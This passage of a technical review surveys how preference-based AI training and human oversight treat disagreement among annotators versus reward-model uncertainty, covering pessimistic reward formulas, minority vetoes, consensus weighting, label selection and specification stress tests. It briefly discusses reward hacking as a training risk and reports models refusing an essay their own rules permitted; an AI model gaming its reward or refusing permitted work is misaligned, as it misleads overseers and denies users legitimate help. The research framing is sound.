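$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $p$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. A large $\beta$ therefore means a weak push towards reward, whereas in the earlier formula for the trained policy it meant a strong one.

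Three existing rules follow from this formula. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't change anything and the effective reward is the average. When $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can make any change without penalty and the effective reward is the worst score. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, the average minus a penalty for variance.

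Suppose a response's reward is equally likely to be +2 or −2, and $\beta = 1$. The average of $e^{-r}$ is $(e^{-2} + e^{2})/2 = 3.76$, and $-\log 3.76$ is about −1.33. The adversary puts 98% of the probability on −2, which lowers the expected reward to −1.93. Adding the 0.60 penalty for this shift gives −1.33.

| $\beta$ | Effective reward | Average minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
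| 1 | −1.33 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1.65 | −4 |
| 0.1 | −1.93 | −20 |

With two opposed scores, the variance penalty soon lowers the reward too far, to below −2, although no score is that low. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, which have too few members to show the shape of the distribution.

A developer could also justify an optimistic version mathematically. The same paper derives one from a different starting point, and it would give this response +1.33. The argument for the pessimistic version is that it guards against reward hacking.

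### Why the source of the spread matters

The result is −1.33 whether the two scores come from a divided public or from reward models that have seen too little data. Hahami and colleagues intend the formula for the second case, and say the variance is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty.

Caution makes sense when two scores differ because of ignorance, since one of them is a mistake. The policy will learn to exploit a score that is wrongly high, whereas a wrongly low score only means missing a good response. Yan, Lou and colleagues argue on similar grounds in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) that scoring too low is safer over a long training run than scoring too high. The caution can also be temporary, because more labels reduce the spread between scores, and the penalty shrinks with it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) targets ignorance more directly,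 by penalising responses whose internal features are unlike those of the responses the policy gave before RLHF.

Pessimism has drawbacks even as a response to ignorance. Yan and colleagues warn that training on the worst score alone gives mediocre results everywhere and depends heavily on which reward models are in the set. They therefore mix the worst score with the score of the most confident model. Ensemble members can also share an error, and then their scores agree and there is no penalty.

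With a divided public, neither score is a mistake, and the penalty is permanent. It can also favour a response that nobody likes, as these invented scores show:

| Response | Half the public | Other half | Average | Effective reward, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the friend | +2 | −2 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Stay out of it | −2 | +2 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Urge the partner to confess | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
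| Refuse to discuss it | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the policy never produces a response urging the partner to confess, pessimism selects the refusal, which everyone dislikes. When that compromise is available, pessimism selects it and averaging doesn't. Changing the weights on the two halves wouldn't make averaging select it, because one of the first two responses always has a weighted score of at least 0. *Position: General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this a general criticism of weighted sums, which can't reach some compromises whatever the weights. A policy that alternated between the first two responses would give each half an average of 0, which beats −0.2, but each user would still get one side's answer.

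### How a minority gets a veto

Suppose instead that 80% of people score a response +2 and 20% score it −2. The average is 1.2, but with $\beta = 1$ the effective reward is −0.46, so the response loses to one that everybody scores 0. Opponents need to be only 12% of people to make the effective reward negative. If they score the response −10, one person in 25,000 is enough, so annotators who understand the rule have a strong reason to exaggerate.

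Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect response highly while two flag it. A veto is useful in this case because the two may have detected an error that the others missed. But in a vote about values, a veto lets a small group decide for everyone.

Some voting rules give minorities a limited veto. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) proposes letting a fifth of the voters exclude up to a fifth of the options, the ones most harmful to them, but voters can't help block an option they approve of. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) uses a related rule, the proportional veto core, to choose statements that a divided group could accept. This rule guarantees some influence to cohesive groups of every size. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a family of rules with adjustable protection for minorities.

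Such a veto depends only on a group's size, so the group gains nothing by exaggerating its scores. But the list of options matters a great deal. If five of ten candidate responses are rewordings of the same offensive joke, a fifth of the voters can block only two of the five.

### Other ways to act on conflict

A protected minimum is less drastic than maximising the worst score. *Projection Optimization* (2025) formalises it by requiring the lowest of several rewards to stay above a threshold. Urging the partner to confess is the only response in the table that qualifies when the threshold is −0.5 for each half of the public, and no single response qualifies when it is 0.

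The case for using a minimum instead of an average is that an average can rise even when a small group loses. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves this with two policies, one of which gives most preferences a benefit and the rest an equally large loss. If the losing preferences make up 10% of the total, the average still rises by 80% of the benefit.

Someone has to decide which groups or principles get the protection. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for a non-negotiable floor under a system's objectives, and accepts that this would rule out a vast range of people's actual preferences. A minimum for a small group is also hard to enforce when there is little data about what the group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested a method that trains a reward model for each group and then maximises the reward of the worst-off group. The minority's results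 came near the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the population. Conflict and uncertainty therefore interact, since a group that most needs protection may also be the one whose estimated reward is most uncertain.

Bao and colleagues also list options that don't impose one verdict on everyone:

- The policy can present several answers. This works for a question about ethics, but an AI agent that has to send or not send an email can't do both. If the spread in the scores comes from ignorance, it may also present a settled question as a controversy.
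- It can ask the user a clarifying question. That helps when the dispute is over what a vague prompt means. It doesn't help when the user's meaning is clear and other people object to the request. Questions also cost the user time, and Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge scores them below direct answers.
- It can adapt to the user, for example with a router like PRISM's. Two users can then get different levels of detail without harming anyone. But a user who wants a former colleague's private address shouldn't get it just because they value helpfulness over privacy, since the colleague has an interest too. Adaptation can also turn into telling people what they want to hear.

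A stated compromise is still necessary when one decision binds everyone, as with a company's basic rules for its models. The developer can publish the rule behind the compromise and the reasons for it, so that people who lose under it can at least contest it. But people who disagree about the answer may also disagree about that rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that bringing more viewpoints into training doesn't by itself solve the problems of combining them.

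### Training that favours consensus

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (ICML 2026) treats disagreement mainly as a sign of unreliable labels. Its method, reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), assumes that every pair of responses has a hidden true preference, either for one response or for neither. RGPO estimates these preferences together with each annotator's chance of reporting them correctly. It gives more weight to annotators who often match the estimated preferences, which changes the estimates, and repeats the calculation until they settle.

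RGPO then drops every pair that it infers to be a tie and weights the others by consensus. If $H$ is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, in bits, the weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a 70–30 pair 0.56 and an evenly split pair 0.5. The weighting is fairly mild, so dropping pairs is the stronger intervention. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% under equal voting to 29%, and on HelpSteer2 it rose from 12% to 32%.

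The researchers tested RGPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred responses from Llama 3 8B, trained on MultiPref, to those from an older GPT-4 model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 31.6% | 30.3% | 36.9% |
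| Ordinary DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Consensus weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability-based labels only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from relabeling the pairs, which included dropping ties. Consensus weights helped only when combined with the new labels. When the researchers used unscaled $1-H$ as the weight, which gives evenly split pairs zero weight, the length-adjusted score was 35.5%, no better than ordinary DPO. They attribute this to the smaller weights, which weaken training overall.

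These benchmarks reward general quality, so they can't show whether RGPO serves people in the minority. Consistent minority voters can get low reliability estimates, which reduce their influence on training. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify annotators, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list instead. RGPO still improved most results there, so at least part of its benefit may not depend on knowing who is reliable. When training drops a contested pair, the policy's behaviour in such cases depends on its starting point and on what it learns from other pairs, so dropping the pair doesn't make the policy neutral about it.

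Other researchers disagree about whether to train on conflicts between principles. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) gives less weight to pairs in which the preferred response does worse on a separate criterion, such as safety. This reduced the loss on that criterion in all four areas tested and largely preserved what the policy learned from preferences. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) found conflicting pairs useful. Conflicts made up 50–60% of the pairs its method selected for labeling on PKU-SafeRLHF and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

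The two results are compatible. In the objective-conditioned method, each judgement belongs to a known objective, so opposite judgements don't contradict each other. In the other method, the developer has already decided to protect one criterion.

### One penalty for both signals

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures ignorance and disagreement separately, then adds them together. An action with an estimated value of $\mu$ gets the score

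$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(a\,\sigma_m + b\,\sigma_h)}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the spread between ensemble members and $\sigma_h$ the spread between annotators. In the experiments, $\lambda$ was 2 and both weights were 0.5, so the denominator was $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$. One unit of ignorance therefore had exactly the same effect as one unit of disagreement.

In the main test of *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, a simulated agent moved around a small grid with a goal worth 10 points and a trap that gave 4 points but was actually harmful. An ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times. An agent with the penalty made 9 visits when the penalty was based only on the annotators' spread, 4 when it was based only on the ensemble's spread, and an average of 0 when it was based on both.

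The two signals therefore complemented each other, but the test hardly involved conflict. It simulated three annotators by adding random noise to the true reward, so they had no lasting differences of opinion. One annotator was much noisier in traps than elsewhere, which made their spread wider in traps by design.

The formula also rewards uncertainty when values are negative. If $\mu$ is −4 and the two spreads add up to 1, the score is −2, which is higher than the score for a value of −3 with no uncertainty. This would be a problem for a Bradley–Terry reward model, where the zero point is arbitrary. Hahami and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the result.

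### Has anyone tested separate treatment?

None of these experiments isolates the benefit of treating conflict and ignorance differently. That would require holding the two estimates fixed and changing only how training uses them. The grid experiment compared one signal with two, but always applied the same penalty.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, although its method chooses among finished responses and doesn't train the policy. It applies the pessimistic formula first to the spread in people's satisfaction and then across several reward models, with a separate setting for each step. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, the best version raised the average human rating from 7.62 to 8.34 and cut the typical spread between raters from 1.00 to 0.65. The gain was only 0.125 on the 20% with the least disagreement.

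However, the method doesn't use the step across reward models when it works from human ratings. The rise in the average rating is also hard to explain by better compromises alone, because no rule can beat picking the response with the highest true average, which the baseline tried to do. Unless the improvement is due to chance, it must come from correcting the baseline's errors about quality, which is closer to handling ignorance than conflict.

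When human ratings aren't available, Zou and colleagues reword each response and measure how much the reward model's score changes. The size of the change correlated with human disagreement at 0.65, or 0.41 after they controlled for average reward and length. But an unstable score could equally mean that the reward model doesn't know how to judge the response, rather than that people disagree about it.

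*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) comes closest to testing different actions for different cases. During training, the method estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or uninformative. It learns from correct labels as usual, trains in the opposite direction on reversed ones, and discourages a strong preference on uninformative ones. With a small model, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, averaged over four benchmarks. It won 57.6% without the action for uninformative pairs, and 53.4% when it only gave less weight to doubtful pairs.

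Different actions therefore helped, but Cho and colleagues chose the four benchmarks that showed the clearest trend. On two others, MT-Bench and HH-RLHF, the full method scored below 50%. The method also separates wrong labels from weak preferences, not ignorance from conflict. It does this using the policy's current preferences, so it could treat a sincere minority vote as an error and train against it. On MultiPref, the average weight on "uninformative" was 0.081 for unanimous pairs and only 0.090 for pairs that divided the annotators.

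## Does an explicit record of conflict help human overseers?

Training has to do something with every preference pair, but a person overseeing the system can study the few that matter. An explicit record of conflict could show where to look. Whether it helps depends on the task, and each task needs its own comparison:

- When buying labels, a developer can afford expert judgements on only some cases. The record helps if choosing cases by estimated ignorance removes more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, for the same number of labels. It should also beat rules that need no such estimate, such as choosing the cases with the fewest labels.
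- When people review cases, the record helps if reviewers who see conflict and ignorance separately catch more mistakes per hour than reviewers who see one combined score or a random sample.
- When a company repairs its written rules, the record helps if the cases that divide people or models contain more real contradictions and gaps than other cases do. The repaired rules should also lead to better decisions, not just more agreement.

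### Where to buy labels

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, ran the first comparison. A language model acts as a judge and predicts how a pool of experts would divide among the possible labels. Lail's method treats the prediction as a number of votes already cast. That number, the trust $\lambda$, comes from a regression on items that already have some labels:

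$$\log \lambda = \beta_0 + \beta^\top z$$

The features in $z$ include the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how closely the item resembles labelled ones. The regression finds the weights $\beta$ that make the collected labels most probable. An item with $n$ real labels has $\lambda + n$ units of evidence in total.

Suppose the judge predicts an even split between two labels, with a trust of 5, on two items. One has no labels yet, and the other has ten, split five and five. The estimate is 50–50 for both, so their total uncertainty is the same. But in Lail's model, one more label is expected to reduce the squared error by

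$$\frac{G}{(\lambda + n + 1)^2}$$

where $G$ is 0.5 for an even split. That is 0.014 for the unlabelled item and 0.002 for the other, so a new label is worth seven times as much on the first.

Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to precise. Up to ten actual rolls served as labels. The ignorance estimate had a correlation of 0.66 with the real error and 0.08 with the die's true spread. The spread estimate had a correlation of 0.45 with the true spread and −0.12 with the error.

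The judge's stated confidence was not a useful guide to the accuracy of the predictions. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but only 15 when the description was precise and the predictions were almost perfect.

The dice test favoured the method because Lail gave the regression the type of description as a feature. Real cases rarely come with such a clear sign of what the judge knows. Total uncertainty also correlated with error at 0.57, not far below 0.66. The test also doesn't involve conflict, because a die's spread is pure noise.

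The second test used ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgements per example. Each example started with 0 to 10 labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the examples to receive more. Lail measured how much closer the extra labels brought the estimates to the judgements of held-out annotators.

| Rule for choosing examples | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
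| Largest expected gain from one label | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Judge's stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But ignorance's lead over counting labels was 0.7 (95% interval −6.3 to 7.1). Lail's planned comparison of largest expected gain with total uncertainty was inconclusive.

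The regression tied with counting because it gave nearly every prediction the same weight, about five labels' worth, so only the number of labels distinguished one example from another. The study is good evidence against buying labels for a case just because it looks divided, but it doesn't show that a developer needs a model of ignorance to avoid that mistake. Only a preliminary simulation supports the routing rule that uses separate estimates for value disagreement and missing data.

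### Which cases people should review

An overseer may want to see the cases that divide people or the cases where an automatic decision is most likely to do damage. Yadav (2026) found in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* that these can be different cases. The study used a cheap commercial moderation model and 142,658 online comments, each with the share of raters who called it toxic.

The model's confidence in its verdict had an AUROC of 0.46 for finding the quarter of comments with the most disagreement. Yadav also asked the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, and averaged how undecided the answers were. This average had an AUROC of 0.75 for the same task. Similarly, fact-checking judges that pick a side can often find evidence for both sides when asked directly. But the model's confidence in its verdict worked better than the average for choosing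 which comments to send to a person to reduce serious mistakes.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two aims diverge. Leaving up a toxic comment has a loss of 4, and removing a harmless one has a loss of 1. If a share $p$ of raters call a comment toxic, Yadav's formula gives an expected loss of $4p$ for leaving it up and $1-p$ for removing it. When raters split evenly, removal has the lower expected loss, 0.5. When 20% call the comment toxic, both actions have an expected loss of 0.8. A human decision therefore prevents more expected loss on the second comment, even though raters disagree more about the first.

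The narrower questions don't always help much. On 435 comments that several models scored, they raised this model's AUROC only from 0.562 to 0.607, and classifiers built to detect toxicity did better using their ordinary confidence scores.

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, choose cases by a different kind of conflict, between the reward model and the original policy. They sample several responses to a prompt and compare how high the reward model scores each one with how likely the policy was to write it:

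$$\text{conflict} = \left|\frac{r - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi - \mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

The means and standard deviations are calculated over the responses to that prompt. A response scores 2 if its reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 0.5 standard deviations below. The framework sends prompts with high scores and opposed rankings to a reviewer, retrains the reward model on the feedback, and then trains the policy.

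This score can be high even when people's values don't differ. If everyone agrees that a response is harmful but the reward model has never seen that type of harm, the two models may conflict strongly. The score is low when both models rank the responses the same way, even if the public is split. Liu and colleagues attribute many of the conflicts to "shared ignorance", although in some the reward model is rightly correcting the policy.

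To create such gaps, they trained a small policy and a smaller reward model on mostly different categories of harm. In a second experiment, they trained the two for helpfulness on mostly different prompts. They used stronger AI models in place of human reviewers. The table gives the results at the strictest conflict threshold, with feedback from a stronger reward model.

| Training | Harm score (lower is better) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
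|---|---|---|
| No extra feedback | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Feedback on random cases | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Feedback on high-conflict cases | −2.90 | 3.36 |

High-conflict cases also beat random ones when GPT-4o gave the feedback. Liu and colleagues note that stricter thresholds gave better results with fewer cases, and attribute this to the more extreme conflicts. But random selection also improved when they cut it to the same smaller number of cases, from 2.27 to −0.64 on the harm score, so something else was contributing. Comparing high-conflict cases with an equal number of random ones gives stronger evidence. That evidence supports reviewing likely errors in the reward model, but not recording disagreement between people.

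*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI systems that prescribe medicines. The clinicians preferred to see a summary of the competing options when the evidence supported several treatments, but preferred the AI to abstain when it had seen too few similar patients. These are stated preferences, and no published study appears to have measured whether reviewers decide better when they see the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

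### Which written rules need repair

Models trained on the same written rules sometimes behave differently, and the rules may be why. To stress-test model specifications, Zhang and colleagues, from Anthropic and other organisations, built requests from 150,000 pairs of values, drawn from a list of 3,307, and added versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. A language model rated the responses of twelve models from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The team measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these ratings across the models, using whichever value in the pair divided them more.

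The five OpenAI models in the study all failed the check against OpenAI's rules on 0.7% of requests where they behaved alike, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. One contradiction in the rules is that a model must assume users mean well but must also withhold dangerous information, so any answer to some research questions breaks a rule. Reading divisive cases also exposed gaps in the rules. For example, all five models refused to explain how to build a weapon for self-defence, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The rules gave the evaluators no basis for preferring those more useful refusals.

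The 9.7% figure depends on a majority vote among three AI evaluators, which often disagreed. If one objection is enough to fail a response, the figure is 49.4%. A failed check also doesn't prove that a rule is defective. Zhang and colleagues give examples of the defects but don't count them.

Checking for disagreement between models can also miss defects in the rules. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the rules they should present any point of view. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, that models can differ because of their training even when a rule is sound, and can all resolve a contradictory rule the same way.

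They searched the text of OpenAI's rules instead. Their system split the August 2026 version into 405 rules, grouped related ones, and asked a language model to find contradictions. Each report had to describe a concrete situation, show that no response could satisfy both rules, and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. Human reviewers confirmed 5 of the 13 reports. In one confirmed report, a developer's program needs only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule forbids adding a comment, and another requires the model to point out the false premise.

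Without the demand for proof, the same search produced 221 reports, of which 3 described real defects. A reviewer would read about 74 reports for each defect found, compared with fewer than 3 for the full method. Xie and colleagues didn't compare the full method with using disagreement between models to find defects, so it isn't known which finds more for the same effort.

Once someone finds a defect, it is tempting to judge the repair by how much agreement increases. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) use disagreements between models from different companies to find unclear passages in content-moderation rules. An AI tool drafts a correction, and a person accepts or rejects it. Disagreement between models was up to 57 times lower with the resulting documents than with one-paragraph definitions.

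People or models can agree on a wrong answer. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models which legal and regulatory requirements a fixed procedure could check and which needed judgement. More detailed instructions raised agreement between the models (kappa) from 0.20–0.50 to 0.55–0.69 without making their answers more correct. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes automatic revisions that ranked the rules and added exemptions, and notes that these changes may reduce inconsistency partly by narrowing the possible judgements. Clifford and colleagues treat disagreement between ways of applying the same principles as a measure of how much the text leaves open, but someone still has to decide how to fill those gaps.

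### When disagreement is worth keeping

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that disagreement can improve knowledge as well as fairness. It adds little to routine work and is most useful when a task is complex or uncertain, or depends on experience that only some people have, even if the question has a right answer. For example, one evaluator may notice a privacy risk because she knows of another dataset that could be combined with the system's output, and a majority vote would discard her warning.

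They don't think every minority view deserves preservation. Belonging to a marginalised group doesn't automatically give someone the relevant expertise, so adding annotators from that group may not add the missing knowledge. An exchange of reasons matters most, because people who expect to be challenged look for better evidence, and their reasons help others judge how much weight an objection deserves.

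This complicates the advice to use expert labels on cases of ignorance rather than conflict. The developer may learn nothing from ten more votes on a divided case, while one explanation from the minority could show that the majority missed a fact. A conflict score can identify the case, but the record should also include the explanation. Fazelpour and Fleisher base their argument on philosophy and research into human groups, so it has not been tested on reward models.

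### What the record costs

Collecting explanations and reviewing pairs both take time and can cause friction. Suppose 15% of pairs are contested and each review takes ten minutes. With a detector about as good as those tested on human preferences, roughly 23% of flagged pairs would be contested, so reviewers would find one every 43 minutes on average, compared with every 67 minutes under random sampling. They would still spend most of their time on false alarms.

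False alarms can also influence the people who are supposed to catch them. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI judges flagged problems in AI-generated video advertisements. Reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about how the product looked, but precision was only 46% when measured against labels from people who couldn't see the findings. A reviewer who sees "contested" next to a case may likewise find a conflict they would not otherwise have seen. Developers could check for this by hiding the flag on a random share of cases.

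Annotators may exaggerate their preferences if they know that conflict has consequences. Suppose a pair goes to review whenever annotators on both sides report strong preferences. If three annotators strongly prefer A, a fourth who slightly prefers B can force a review by reporting a strong preference. Asking again wouldn't expose this, because the annotator can repeat the answer. Limiting how many strong preferences each person can report would help, but it would also restrict people who often have good reason to object.

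Designers can record a conflict and then ignore it. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that an AI system's written principles include minority wordings of contested provisions, which its writers would revisit at scheduled reviews. Publishing these wordings would let outsiders see which views lost. A provision counts as contested only if disagreement survives informed discussion and follows social divisions. But the proposal deliberately leaves the model's behaviour to whoever trains and deploys it, so a company could publish the minority wording and train only on the majority's.

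Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose closing that gap by requiring a system to resolve each value conflict under an explicit policy, disclose the rule it used and keep logs for auditors. They have tested the idea only on a toy benchmark.
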